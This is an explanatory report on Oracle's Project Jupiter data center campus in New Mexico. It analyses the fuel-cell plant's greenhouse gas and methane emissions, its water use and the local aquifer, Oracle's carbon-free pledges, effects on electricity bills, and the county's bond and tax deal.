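The draft permit limits the plant's carbon dioxide emissions indirectly by capping its yearly fuel use. Oxidizing the maximum amount of typical gas would produce about 8.2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The department expects the operator to recalculate emissions every year from the plant's actual operation, so the public should eventually have better numbers than those in the application.

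### Emissions per megawatt-hour

The draft permit's total works out to 818 pounds of CO2e per megawatt-hour. The October cap should leave this rate almost unchanged because it lowers emissions and output together.

| Source of electricity | Pounds per MWh |
|---|---|
| Turbine plan, at full load | 1,130 |
| Fuel-cell application, with the 15% margin | 941 |
| Draft permit for the fuel cells | 818 |
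| Arizona–New Mexico grid, average in 2022 | about 780 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | about 725 |

The combined-cycle figure assumes an efficiency of 55% on a higher heating value basis, and many existing plants are less efficient. Under this assumption, the fuel cells would emit about 13% more carbon dioxide than the best conventional gas technology, but far less NOx.

The grid figure, from an EPA database, averages coal and gas plants with nuclear, solar and wind power, and it has been falling. An average is a poor guide to the emissions from adding a 1,600 MW campus to the grid, because nuclear plants and solar farms already sell all they can produce. Utilities would meet most of the new demand by running gas and coal plants harder or by building new ones. Connecting the campus to the grid would probably not have cut emissions much unless new clean generation came with it.

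In an older technical note, Bloom Energy says its fuel cells emit 679 to 833 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with 970 for natural gas plants. The company argues that each unit of electricity its fuel cells generate replaces a unit from another source. That can be true where a customer already draws power from the grid, but Project Jupiter's demand is new and its microgrid would be separate from the grid. The fuel cells would not displace any existing power plant, so nearly all of their emissions would be additional.

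The draft permit's 818 pounds is near the top of Bloom's range, where its older, less efficient cells would probably fall. Pinyon (2026), a consultant to the city of Hilliard, Ohio, also used a high figure, 833 pounds, to check Bloom's modeling of a proposed data center plant. At 1,600 MW, Bloom's full range corresponds to 4.8 to 5.8 million tons a year. Oracle's 5.7 million tons is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of the site's carbon dioxide emissions, provided that little gas leaks.

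### The gap between the fuel limit and the total

The draft permit's fuel limit implies a rate of about 765 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for gas with 1,030 Btu per cubic foot, 53 pounds less than the greenhouse gas total implies. The difference is about 570,000 tons a year.

The applicant probably used different assumptions for the two numbers. Gas with a higher heating value usually contains more carbon per cubic foot, so the same fuel limit could result in emissions of 720 to 824 pounds across the range of heating values in the tariff included in Yucca Growth Infrastructure's application. The tariff also allows the gas to contain up to 2% carbon dioxide, which would pass through the cells unchanged and add as much as 15 pounds.

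The 54% efficiency that Bloom Energy (2025) advertises also supports this, since it implies about 820 pounds if Bloom used the lower heating value. The applicant may have used this efficiency to calculate the greenhouse gas total and a volume of gas to calculate the fuel limit.

Escaped methane could also explain the difference. If 0.7% of the gas escaped without reacting, its warming effect would add the equivalent of about 53 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. This is less likely than the other explanations, which require only ordinary differences in gas quality or efficiency. Yucca could settle the question by publishing the heating value, efficiency and methane losses behind each number.

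### Methane at the site

Methane warms the climate far more than the carbon dioxide it would have become in a fuel cell. Over a century, a ton of methane has about 28 times the warming effect of a ton of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years the factor is about 80, because methane does most of its warming before it breaks down in the air.

Yucca estimates that starting up the sulfur-removal units would vent 16.45 tons of methane and that replacing their filters would vent 10.97 tons in a later year. The larger amount is equivalent to about 460 tons of carbon dioxide, which is negligible for a plant of this size.

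The draft permit allows up to 2% of the gas entering the site not to reach the fuel cells. At the full fuel limit, that 2% would contain about 58,000 tons of methane a year, some 3,500 times what Yucca expects to vent. If all of it escaped, it would be equivalent to 1.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year with each ton of methane counted as 28 tons of carbon dioxide, or 4.6 million tons with each counted as 80.

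A loss that large is unlikely because it would waste gas the operator had paid for and could create a serious fire risk. But the operator's meters, which have a 2% margin of error, could miss it. If the inlet meter read 2% low and the meters at the cells read 2% high, a plant that lost 5.8% of its gas would appear to deliver 98% and pass. If both errors were reversed, a plant with no leaks would appear to lose about 4% and fail.

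If each fuel-cell unit has its own meter, random errors will largely cancel when the operator adds up thousands of readings. An error in the single inlet meter will not cancel, and neither will a calibration fault that all the unit meters share. More accurate meters would help, and so would regular surveys with infrared cameras, which can show leaks directly.

The 98% rule also does not count methane that enters a fuel cell, fails to react and leaves through the stack. The stack tests would not detect this methane either, because they cover volatile organic compounds, and the federal definition of that group excludes methane. The carbon monoxide results would be an indirect indicator, since a unit that oxidizes its leftover fuel poorly should emit more of both gases. Adding methane to the tested pollutants would be a simple fix.

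### Leaks before the gas arrives

The totals in the permit documents leave out emissions from wells, processing plants and pipelines. The size of these emissions depends partly on where the gas comes from. The application includes a tariff from Transwestern Pipeline, which collects gas from West Texas, the Texas and Oklahoma panhandles and the San Juan Basin in northwestern New Mexico. The Permian Basin, an oil and gas field under West Texas and southeastern New Mexico, is the closest of these sources to the campus and a likely supplier, though the tariff alone does not prove that the gas comes from there.

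Measurements of Permian leakage vary widely. Yuzhong Zhang and colleagues used satellite data from 2018 and 2019 to estimate that 3.7% of the gas produced there escaped. Yuanlei Chen and colleagues surveyed the New Mexico side from the air at about the same time and estimated 9.4%. Both estimates may be too old to apply to the gas Project Jupiter would buy. New Mexico has since adopted rules that require producers to capture 98% of their gas by the end of 2026, and more recent surveys have generally found lower rates.

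The table applies several rates to a plant running at 1,600 MW. It counts all the leakage per unit of gas delivered:

| Share of produced gas that leaks | Methane (tons a year) | CO2e over 100 years (million tons) | CO2e over 20 years (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 38,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 3.7% | 72,000 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 9.4% | 194,000 | 5.4 | 15.5 |

A methane leakage rate of 3.7% would add about a third to the site's 5.7 million tons of emissions if warming is measured over a century, and would double the total if it is measured over 20 years. A 1% rate would add a modest amount.

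These figures probably attribute too much methane to the data center. Many Permian wells exist mainly to produce oil, with gas as a by-product, so a full accounting would attribute some of the methane to the oil. However, a large new buyer makes gas production more profitable. The leakage rate is the largest uncertainty in the project's climate effect, and the air permit does not reduce that uncertainty. Oracle could reduce it by buying gas only from producers whose leakage an independent party has measured.

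### Oracle's carbon-free pledges

In its October announcement, Oracle committed to matching 100% of Project Jupiter's energy with carbon-free energy by 2031 and to meeting the goals of New Mexico's Energy Transition Act before 2045.

Oracle's first pledge came with a request for proposals. Norman (2026), in *Oracle seeks 2GW of renewables for New Mexico data centre complex*, reported that Oracle wanted solar, wind, geothermal and other renewable projects in New Mexico that could start operating between 2027 and 2031. Oracle said it would "prioritise and fund" those that could be ready soonest. A request for proposals is an early step and does not oblige Oracle to buy what developers offer.

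Matching means buying as much carbon-free electricity as a site uses, usually totaled over a year, even if that electricity never reaches the site. Project Jupiter's connection to the public grid would be too small for solar and wind farms elsewhere in the state to power the campus. The fuel cells would use the same amount of gas and emit the same pollution with or without the purchases. This is why county commissioners had the doubts that Willis reported in October.

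The renewable electricity purchases could still reduce emissions elsewhere. At 1,600 MW, the campus would use about 14 million MWh a year. If an equal amount of new renewable electricity displaced gas and coal power emitting 800 to 1,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh, it would avoid 5.6 to 7 million tons a year, about as much as the fuel cells would emit. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so full matching could in principle cancel the site's direct emissions, but it would not cancel the methane leaks.

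Whether Oracle's spending on renewable power reduces total emissions depends mostly on whether it leads to projects that would not otherwise have been built. State law already requires New Mexico's utilities to buy more renewable power, so if Oracle takes over a solar farm that a utility would have used, total emissions may hardly change. Timing also matters, because a solar farm produces most of its power around midday, when the grid may already have plenty, while the fuel cells run all night. Some companies now match their electricity use with renewable generation hour by hour, which is much harder and more meaningful. Oracle did not define "matching" in its October announcement.

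Two gigawatts would also fall well short of 100% if most of it were solar or wind. At an average of 30% of their rated output, 2 GW of solar panels would generate 5.3 million MWh a year, or 38% of what the campus would use. The same capacity of wind farms, averaging 40%, would supply half. Oracle would need roughly 4 GW of wind or 5.3 GW of solar to match the campus's annual use. Geothermal plants run almost constantly, so 2 GW of them would be enough, but that is about half of the geothermal capacity now operating in the United States. Unless Oracle plans further purchases, the 2 GW request is inconsistent with the 100% pledge.

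The pledge also does not cover the years before 2031. A year of full operation before then would add as much as 5.7 million tons of greenhouse gases, and any matching would depend on what Oracle had arranged by that time.

### What state law requires

The Energy Transition Act of 2019 requires New Mexico's investor-owned utilities to get 50% of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2030 and 80% by 2040. By 2045 all of it must come from sources that emit no carbon. Rural electric cooperatives have similar targets but more time to reach the zero-carbon one.

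These duties apply to companies that sell electricity to the public, so they do not cover a private microgrid serving one campus. Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity criticized this loophole. State Senator Jeff Steinborn proposed requiring microgrids to be carbon-free by 2045, which would be largely unnecessary if the Act already did so. The Act's one direct limit on power-plant emissions, 1,100 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, applies only to large coal plants, though the fuel cells would meet it.

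The microgrid does not appear to have a legal duty to comply with the Act, although Oracle's July reference to a "clearer path toward compliance" suggests one. Oracle's offer is voluntary, and its content is unclear. If Oracle means to run the campus itself on carbon-free power, the fuel cells must change fuel, capture their carbon dioxide or shut down before 2045. If it means to meet the goals through matching, the fuel cells could keep running on natural gas indefinitely. Pitcock's promise in March came closer to the first meaning because it concerned the microgrid itself, but the October announcement does not repeat it.

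The draft permit contains neither of Oracle's pledges, so the state could not use it to enforce them. It would bind Yucca and Bloom, not Oracle, which is the tenant. Oracle's October announcement also includes the standard warning that its statements about future plans are subject to material risks. Oracle promised a public, independently verified dashboard covering air, noise, heat, light and water use at the site, but did not list its energy purchases among the topics.

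The output cap is the only one of Oracle's recent climate commitments with a clear route to enforcement, because exceeding it would be a violation if the state adopts it as a permit condition. The others would need a new law or a contract that someone outside the company could enforce.

### Hydrogen, biogas and carbon capture

Oracle says the fuel cells could switch to hydrogen or biogas, but getting enough of either fuel would be a bigger obstacle than the equipment.

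Running the campus at 1,600 MW on hydrogen would take about 700,000 metric tons a year, assuming 50% efficiency. The United States produces around 10 million metric tons a year, nearly all of it from fossil fuels. Making hydrogen from natural gas without capturing the carbon dioxide would cause more emissions than feeding the gas directly to the fuel cells. Making it from water with renewable electricity would avoid those emissions, but would use about 37 million MWh a year to deliver 14 million MWh to the campus. It would make more sense to use most of that electricity directly and save hydrogen for long periods with little sun or wind.

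Blending hydrogen into natural gas would reduce carbon dioxide emissions only slightly at first. A cubic foot of hydrogen holds about a third as much energy as a cubic foot of natural gas, so a blend with 20% hydrogen by volume would reduce emissions by about 7%.

Biogas would need fewer equipment changes, but supply is again the obstacle. A large landfill project produces a few million cubic feet of pipeline-quality gas a day, and the campus would use about 240 million. Oracle would need dozens of such projects and would have to outbid other buyers. Biogas could supply a small share of the fuel but is very unlikely to replace natural gas here.

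Carbon capture looks more plausible, because the carbon dioxide leaving the fuel side of the cells is already concentrated. It remains so only if this exhaust stays separate from the air flowing through the other side. Capture would also require collecting the carbon dioxide from as many as 2,275 clusters, each producing about 2,500 tons a year, then compressing it and sending it to a storage site. Adding capture equipment later could mean rebuilding much of the exhaust system.

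The draft permit includes no carbon-capture equipment, and installing any would require a new approval. The developers would also need a pipeline and deep wells able to take about 14,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a day. A federal tax credit of $85 for each metric ton stored could bring in more than $400 million a year, which might make the investment worthwhile. The $1 million Oracle offered for carbon-capture research in New Mexico would pay for about one day of capture at the plant, at $50 to $100 a ton. Preparing for capture would cost least before construction, when Oracle could design the exhaust ducts for it and leave space for compressors.

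## Water use

Oracle's promise of "negligible" water use covers two systems, the fuel cells and the computer cooling, which each need a large first fill and then very little. The campus would also need drinking water for its staff, and its builders already use well water. Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter’s Water Use*, gave Oracle's fullest figures in August:

| Use | First fill (gallons) | Later use (gallons a year) | Supply |
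|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 960,000 | 167,000 | Non-potable well water |
| Cooling for four data centers | 10 million | Up to 1,000 | Non-potable well water |
| Kitchens and restrooms | None | About 7.3 million | Public drinking water |
| Construction | Not in Oracle's figures | Not in Oracle's figures | Non-potable well water |

Oracle compared the project's water use to that of nine households, but left out water used by staff. The fuel cells and cooling would use 13.5 million gallons over 15 years, or 900,000 a year, which is about what nine households use. Oracle expects staff to use an average of 20,000 gallons a day, which raises the total to about 8.2 million gallons a year, or the use of 82 households. That is still modest for an industrial site of this size.

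### Water for electricity

The fuel cells need steam to turn methane into hydrogen but produce none when cold, so Bloom Energy supplies a water distribution module that feeds the power modules during start-up. Once the cells generate current, they recycle part of the water they make. Bloom Energy's (2026) data sheet for the 325 kW server lists the water requirement as "None during normal operation".

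The surplus water leaves through the stacks as vapor. The fuel cells form it from hydrogen in the gas and oxygen in the air, and at an output of 1,600 MW it would come to roughly 2.7 million gallons a day.

The first fill is about 120 gallons for each of the roughly 8,000 fuel cell servers. In April, Pitcock (2026) mentioned only this fill in *Project Jupiter Water Facts* and said the system needed no more water under normal conditions. Oracle later added 167,000 gallons a year for maintenance, most likely to restart equipment after servicing. Crews would replace about a fifth of the power modules each year, and refilling a fifth of the plant would take 192,000 gallons, which is close to Oracle's figure. The fuel cells' "negligible" water use therefore averages about 457 gallons a day, less than two households use.

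The gas turbines would have needed far more water than the fuel cells. In April 2026 Nat Chakeres, general counsel at the Office of the State Engineer, put their demand at nearly a million gallons a day, or about 1,100 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is 325,851 gallons). A Project Jupiter attorney had given him the figure in an informal conversation in February, and the office had no documents to support it.

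Oracle neither confirmed nor denied the figure but acknowledged that the turbine plants would use well water and called it essential for emissions control. This is plausible because operators often inject water into a turbine's flame to reduce NOx. Oracle also said that use would fall in colder months, so the million-gallon figure may have been a peak. If it was the average, the switch to fuel cells cut the power plant's water use by more than 99.9%.

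### Cooling the computers

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Many data centers remove it by evaporating water, which they must keep replacing. In its July letter to the state, Oracle (2026) described a different design for Project Jupiter, "direct-to-chip, closed-loop, non-evaporative cooling". In such a system, pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The warm liquid flows through sealed pipes to heat exchangers, which fans cool with outdoor air, and then returns to the chips.

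Each of the four buildings needs about 2.5 million gallons to fill its pipes. Robin (2026) said in *The Facts About Project Jupiter’s Water Usage* that the filling would take two to three years.

Oracle's allowance of 1,000 gallons a year for top-ups looks optimistic. It is 0.01% of the liquid in the system, which leaves little room for leaks and repairs. Oracle spokesman Michael Egbert earlier allowed up to 4,000 gallons. But even a loss of 5% a year would take only 500,000 gallons to replace, as much as five households use. Critics also point out that corrosion can force an operator to replace the liquid. One complete replacement would raise the 15-year total from 13.5 million to 23.5 million gallons, which is still a small amount.

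The well water also needs treatment, because dissolved salts would damage the equipment. Oracle promised to send the treatment byproducts to approved containment or disposal facilities and never to discharge them into the aquifer. Removing salt from brackish water typically turns a fifth to a half of the water into brine. If Oracle's figures count only treated water, the first fills could require 14 to 22 million gallons from the well instead of 11 million.

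Dry cooling's main drawback is that it uses more electricity. Outdoor air cannot cool the liquid below the air's temperature, while evaporation in desert air can cool it to 15 °C or more below that. On a 40 °C afternoon, the fans need more power, and if the chips need cooler liquid, the operator must also run refrigeration compressors. Direct-to-chip systems need less of this extra electricity because they can run on fairly warm liquid. Each 1% increase in the campus's average demand would require about 16 MW and release about 57,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. The fuel cells would use almost no extra water to generate that electricity.

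### Limits on water use

In a September 2025 leaflet, Project Jupiter (2025), the developers promised that ongoing water use would be limited to employees' domestic needs, like those of an office with about 750 workers. That month the county commissioners approved agreements that limit use to an average of 20,000 gallons a day and a peak of 60,000, and commit the developers to closed-loop cooling.

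The water limit in the agreement that commissioners approved did not specify drinking water. Weeks later, the commission's then-chairman, Christopher Schaljo-Hernandez, signed a final version that limited only "potable" use. In December, he and the current chairman, Manuel Sanchez, still insisted that the limit covered the entire campus, including its power plants. Oracle interpreted it as covering only drinking water, and the wording of the signed agreement supports that interpretation.

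The disagreement matters much less with fuel cells, because their 457 gallons a day would barely change the campus's average. But the gap in the contract remains. Commissioner Susana Chaparro has asked for a limit on non-potable water as well, which should barely constrain Oracle if its forecasts are accurate.

The county could sue to enforce the drinking-water limit, but a successful suit to undo the tax agreement could also void that limit. No comparable legal commitment backs Oracle's figure of 168,000 gallons a year for maintenance. Pitcock published the figure in a post warning that plans may change and that Oracle has no duty to update the post. The air permit doesn't limit water use because it regulates emissions.

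The other possible limit is the seller's water right. Fortune (2026) reports that the developers bought rights to 2,400 acre-feet (782 million gallons) a year from a sod farm west of Sunland Park, but Oracle describes a contract to buy water from the existing rights holder. Either way, the right would allow pumping more than 800 times as much water a year as Oracle expects to need.

### The well and the aquifer

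Oracle says it is not drilling new wells for the project and that the seller's total pumping remains below historical levels. However, in October 2025 the sod farm's owner, Santa Teresa Capital, asked the state for permission to drill an emergency well. Its representative, Gilbert Mesa, wrote that failing wells could not supply both the farm and a "large-scale industrial project", and that the project would suffer serious losses without the new well. The same month, a consultant for BorderPlex told county planners that the farm had "excess water". The state engineer's decision to allow the well drew 32 letters of protest.

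The project could increase pumping even if water use stays below historical levels, because the farm selling the water might otherwise have left it underground. The operating campus would have a tiny effect at Oracle's volumes, but Oracle's calculation omits the water used to wet soil and mix concrete.

The wells draw on the Mesilla Basin, the aquifer beneath southern Doña Ana County. Khalsa (2026), a commenter on the air permit, objected that calling water non-potable "does not make it unimportant". The objection is sound because water can be unfit to drink, due to its salt content or how the well was built, and still belong to an aquifer that other wells use. Heavy pumping near the Rio Grande can also draw water out of the river.

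Under a proposed settlement of its water dispute with Texas, New Mexico would have to buy and retire lower Rio Grande water rights totaling more than 18,000 acre-feet a year. The turbine plan's reported demand equals about 6% of that. Oracle's average for the fuel cells and cooling, including the first fill, is less than 3 acre-feet a year, or 0.02%.

### The river in 2026

The river had little water to spare. In April, the federal Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which manages its reservoirs, reported the earliest snowmelt and one of the lowest snowpacks on record, in the third dry year in a row.

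Elephant Butte, the upstream reservoir that stores irrigation water for the region, fell to 1.4% of capacity on July 27, its lowest level since 1971, according to *Elephant Butte Reservoir Runs Low*, a NASA article in Environmental News Network. Its 2025 low was 3.8%, Inside Climate News reported in *Facing Drought and Low Snowpack, Rio Grande States Expect a ‘Challenging’ Year*. Storms raised it to 6.1% by October 30, according to Calibre800's *HASTA EL TOPE LA PRESA DEL ELEFANTE* (2026).

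One wet autumn will not refill the reservoir. Phil King, the irrigation district's water consultant, told its board in August to expect a "critically low supply" in 2027 (Willis, 2026, *EBID told to expect 'critically low' water supply in 2027*). King warned that even a good snowpack might not bring normal runoff because the ground is so dry. The campus would not draw from the reservoir, but farmers pump more from the aquifer when they are short of river water.

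Oracle says it will more than offset its own water use through a partnership with Arable, which gives growers field data for timing their irrigation. It expects the partnership to save 21 million gallons a year in the Rio Grande watershed. That would exceed even the staff's use, but the savings could be far from Santa Teresa, and a farmer who saves water on one field may use it on another.

### The drinking-water utility

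The staff's water would come from the Camino Real Regional Utility Authority (CRRUA), which the county and the city of Sunland Park founded in 2009. It serves an estimated 19,466 people, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Doña Ana County begins separation from struggling water utility*. If each of those people uses about 100 gallons a day, the campus would add around 1% to the utility's demand on an average day and 3% at the contract's peak.

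El Chuqueño's *Water Wrangling, Data Center Dealmaking and Deep Distrust in Sunland Park* reports that in 2023–24 residents received discolored, slimy water and learned that the utility, CRRUA, had delivered arsenic-contaminated water without proper warnings. Arsenic occurs naturally in the region's groundwater, and long-term exposure can cause cancer. In February 2026 CRRUA agreed to pay a $189,000 penalty, which included an increase for "bad faith", according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *CRRUA to pay nearly $200k for drinking water violations* (2026). The department said the water had met quality standards for the previous 12 months but still wanted a court to appoint an independent manager.

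Searchlight New Mexico reported in *Sunland Park's water now meets EPA arsenic standards* (2026) that the water met the federal arsenic standard by October, but that the state still had to rebuild residents' trust. The pipes remained unreliable. In September, a broken line left dozens of residents without water over a weekend (Ramirez, *CRRUA says repairs have been completed on the broken water line*, 2026). Another break later that month led the utility to shut off water to a subdivision. Lopez (2026) described a third outage, on September 22, in *CRRUA restoring water service near Western Playland*.

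These problems predate Project Jupiter, and a customer that uses about as much water as an office would not make them much worse. But CRRUA may not supply the campus for long. County commissioners voted unanimously to leave the utility, which started a four-year exit period, and Sunland Park has set up its own water department.

### The $50 million for water systems

Oracle describes the $50 million as a contribution to local water systems. Under the terms the county published before the September 2025 vote, the developers would receive a 50% break on gross receipts taxes, New Mexico's version of a sales tax. They would return the first $50 million of that relief to the county, which could spend it only on water and wastewater improvements in southern Doña Ana County. The money is therefore better understood as returned tax relief than as a gift on top of their full taxes. It is separate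 from the payments they make in place of property taxes.

The county decides which projects to fund. By August 11, the developers had paid about 80% of the total, or $40 million, and Pitcock expected the rest that month. On November 10, commissioners approved a little over $3 million for CRRUA to clean and refurbish three water tanks (Salas, 2026, *Project Jupiter funds to go to CRRUA for water tank improvements*).

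The county also wants to develop a new supply. The Albuquerque Journal reported that commissioners authorized an application for $10 million in outside funding, with a $5 million match from Project Jupiter money, to study brackish water in the Mesilla Basin and Mount Riley aquifers. Assistant county manager Stephen Lopez said desalination could supply the county for about 800 years, according to The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands*. But desalination uses a lot of energy and leaves brine to dispose of, and repairs to tanks and pipes would help current customers sooner.

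### What critics say is missing

Michigan Public reported in June that no one was certain how much water the project would need because the numbers kept changing. The developers had earlier given figures of 10 million gallons for the first fill and 7.5 million gallons a year after that. The Border Chronicle noted that these figures left out the water for generating power. The yearly figure is close to 20,000 gallons a day, so it probably covers use by staff and does not conflict with Oracle's later numbers. However, the developers did omit the turbine plants' demand, which the county learned of months after approving the project.

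Khalsa asked for an account of all water use, including construction and the energy supply, with enforceable limits. Oracle answered the part about operations with its August figures but did not address the water used to produce the gas, which may be the largest amount. Shale gas production typically uses about one gallon of water per million Btu, so supplying a 1,600 MW plant would take roughly 250,000 gallons a day. That water would come from the gas fields, not from Doña Ana County's aquifer.

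### Fuel cells or cooling design?

The fuel cells account for essentially all of the water saved compared with the developers' turbine plan, up to about a million gallons a day. That plan already included closed-loop cooling, so the April switch to fuel cells saved no water there.

If the campus is instead compared with a turbine-powered one that also uses evaporative cooling, the cooling design would account for roughly 83% to 94% of the total water saving. Removing 1,600 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 15 million gallons a day, and removing a third of it that way would take 5 million. Some data centers use much less water, though. El Paso expects a Meta data center near the state line to average about 400,000 gallons a day. Compared with a cooling system that used that amount, the fuel cells would provide about 70% of the saving and the cooling design about 30%.

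## Electricity bills and the county's financial deal

Oracle's promise to protect residents' electricity rates depends on the campus having its own power plant, which keeps most of its costs out of the local utility's accounts. Before the switch to fuel cells, the developers made the same promise about the gas turbines, which would also have run apart from the public grid. In a September 2025 flyer on the power supply, Project Jupiter (2025), they said homes and businesses would keep the power they need "without higher electric bills". Pitcock repeated the promise in March 2026, and so did Acoma in a statement Prokop reported later that month.

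### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A regulated utility sets its rates to recover its costs. In simplified form, the amount it may collect each year is:

operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × value of its plants and lines)

Regulators divide that amount among homes, businesses and industry. If a data center needs a new power plant and new lines, the utility adds their value to the formula. Other customers pay part of the cost if the data center's rate is too low to cover it, or if the data center closes early. At recent prices, a gas plant large enough for Project Jupiter's estimated 1,600 MW would cost at least $2 billion. At about 10% a year for financing and depreciation, El Paso Electric would have to collect about $200 million more each year.

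Data centers also compete for the power that utilities buy from other producers. They have raised wholesale prices in the Southwest by an estimated 8.6%, according to *Data centers raise Southwest power costs, study finds* (Willis, 2026). Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico supports a bill to protect utility customers from such costs.

A large customer can also lower other customers' bills if it pays more than the extra cost of serving it, because the surplus helps pay for plants and lines the utility already owns. An off-grid campus has neither effect, because El Paso Electric would not have to build or buy wholesale power for it, and the campus would not help pay for the existing grid.

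### El Paso Electric's role

The campus has never been completely separate from the utility. In *Questions from Constituents* (2026), which describes the turbine plan, Project Jupiter's developers said El Paso Electric was supplying a small amount of power for construction, but they had no plans to connect the finished campus. By July, Oracle was planning a small substation, mainly for the offices and equipment testing. In October it proposed a connection to El Paso Electric, according to *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (Salas, 2026).

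The effect of a grid connection depends on its size and purpose. A connection for the offices would hardly matter to El Paso Electric, which has about 2,900 MW of capacity. Full backup for the campus would require the utility to keep additional capacity, equal to more than half of what it has now, available for emergencies, and other customers could pay for some of it. A connection for selling the plant's surplus could lower bills if the power were cheap and Oracle paid for the lines.

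According to the developers, a 2025 law, HB 93, lets a private microgrid connect to a utility if both sides agree and the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission approves the rates. They also say the law requires such microgrids to use only net-zero-carbon resources by 2045. If so, the campus would legally have to stop relying on unabated natural gas by then, even though the Energy Transition Act does not cover it. Oracle would pay for that change under its promise.

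The developers cite a 2019 case as evidence that the commission protects other customers. In that case, the commission ordered the utility PNM to charge Facebook, now Meta, about $39 million for the power line to its data center in Los Lunas, south of Albuquerque. The case shows that regulators can make a data center pay, but also that it may not pay unless they intervene.

A newer case in El Paso shows how an off-grid plant can later affect bills. In December 2026, Texas regulators approved a $500 million gas plant that El Paso Electric will build for a Meta data center. *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026) reports that Meta must pay all of the plant's costs. The plant will start operating off the grid in 2027 but could connect later. Argus Media quotes a filing in which the utility said it planned to request that connection and then include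 the plant's cost in "retail rates".

Electricity customers are better protected at Project Jupiter because El Paso Electric would not own the fuel cells. The utility could include their cost in its rates only if it bought the plant or its power. Either purchase would need regulators' attention, so residents have most reason to watch for a large tie-in with the utility.

Bills in the county may rise regardless of Project Jupiter. El Paso Electric is seeking $70 million more from its customers there, or about $42 a month for an average home (Oza, 2026, *El Paso Electric proposes $70 million rate increase in Doña Ana County*). The project is an unlikely cause, since the utility was supplying it only with construction power. But an increase just before the campus opens would make any later effect of the project on bills harder to identify.

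### Gas prices and pipeline costs

Even an off-grid campus buys gas in the same market as the utilities. If its demand raised the regional price of gas, El Paso Electric would pay more for fuel and pass the increase on to customers. Neither Oracle's April announcement nor the county's draft agreements examine this possibility.

A rough calculation suggests that the campus's demand for gas would raise household electricity bills only slightly. The campus would use about 240 million cubic feet of gas a day, around 1% of what the Permian Basin produces. West Texas gas prices have often fallen below zero because the region had more gas than its pipelines could carry. Even if the campus raised the price by 10 cents per million Btu, a home that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month, half of it from gas plants, would pay about 30 cents more a month. The effect could be larger during a cold spell, when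 wells freeze and demand for gas jumps.

The announcement and the draft agreements also do not cover pipeline costs. The new pipeline would serve only the campus, so its customer should pay for it. The pipeline's owner could ask federal regulators to spread the cost among other gas shippers, though the regulators' general policy is that existing customers should not subsidize an expansion. Prokop reported a cost of $60 million, which would come to perhaps $9 million a year, too little to matter much to households if spread across a large pipeline network.

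Oracle's plan to buy carbon-free power could also affect electricity bills indirectly. Its request for 2 GW of projects in New Mexico puts it in competition with utilities that must buy renewable power under state law. If good sites or grid connections are scarce, those utilities could pay more.

### Who is bound by the rate promise?

Oracle promised to pay all energy costs in its press release and blog posts, and repeated the promise in its July comments to the Environment Department. The draft air permit does not include it as a condition, and none of these documents is a contract that residents or the county could enforce.

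The development companies made a similar promise to the county. Under Doña Ana County's draft *Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), they would pay for the microgrid and its energy, and the project "will not impact existing customers' power reliability or costs". The leases that commissioners approved in September 2025 contain the same pledge, according to journalist Heath Haussamen's *Project Jupiter’s big promises are legally binding* (2025). Haussamen disclosed that his wife, State Representative Sarah Silva, supports the project.

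A pledge in a lease is much stronger than one in a press release, but this one binds Yucca and the companies that own the campus, not Oracle. The agreements, including the water limit, also kept changing after the vote. The draft benefits agreement sets no method for measuring the project's effect on bills and no penalty for raising them, and it would let the companies transfer their obligations to another developer. A resident whose bill rose would depend on the county to sue and prove that the project was responsible.

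Salas reported on December 1 that Oracle had presented a new benefits agreement to the commissioners. If Oracle signed the agreement as a party and its terms covered the tie-in, the county could hold Oracle itself to the rate promise.

### How the bonds work

The county's deal is a tax break in the form of a loan. Commissioners authorized up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which work as follows:

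1. The county issues bonds in stages as the developers build the campus and buy equipment.
2. Private investors buy the bonds, and their money pays for the property. In deals like this, the buyer is often the developer's own affiliate or lender.
3. The county takes legal title to the property and leases it back to the development companies.
4. The companies pay rent that covers what the bondholders are owed. The bondholders have no claim on the county's other money.
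5. County property is exempt from property tax, so the companies owe none while the bonds are outstanding, for up to 30 years. They make a smaller fixed payment instead.

According to a New Mexico county code published by eCode360, the exemption exists because the county holds legal title. Haussamen's list of the approved documents includes separate bond purchase agreements for Yucca and the two groups of campus companies, but does not name the buyers. Who they are matters little to taxpayers, because the buyers carry the risk if the project fails.

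In another flyer, Project Jupiter (2025), the developers told residents that the county would spend no taxpayer money and take on no debt of its own. This describes the bonds fairly but omits the public cost, the tax the county does not collect. Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* reports that New Mexico has issued more than 100 series of such bonds since the 1980s, for companies including Meta.

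### What the developers pay

The $360 million that Oracle advertised in April 2026 is paid in place of property tax, at $12 million a year for 30 years. The $6.9 million is a separate set of donations. Doña Ana County's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) included both seven months before the fuel-cell announcement, so neither was a new benefit of the switch.

| Payment | Total | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
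| In place of property tax | $360 million | $12 million a year for 30 years |
| Community donations | $6.9 million | $6.4 million by the end of 2026, then $50,000 a year for ten years |
| Building permit fees | $4.5 million | 2025–2028 |

Of the donations, $4 million would go to workforce training, $1.5 million to a new Boys and Girls Club, $1 million to habitat restoration, $250,000 to a desalination study and $150,000 to transportation between community college campuses. Oracle's announcement described the desalination donation as funding for "clean drinking water", but the money would pay only for studying a possible plant.

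The county would keep almost $10.8 million of each yearly payment, and school districts would share $1.2 million. The schools' share comes to about $36 million over 30 years, or 10% of the total. The developers had told residents to expect about $2.1 million a year for schools.

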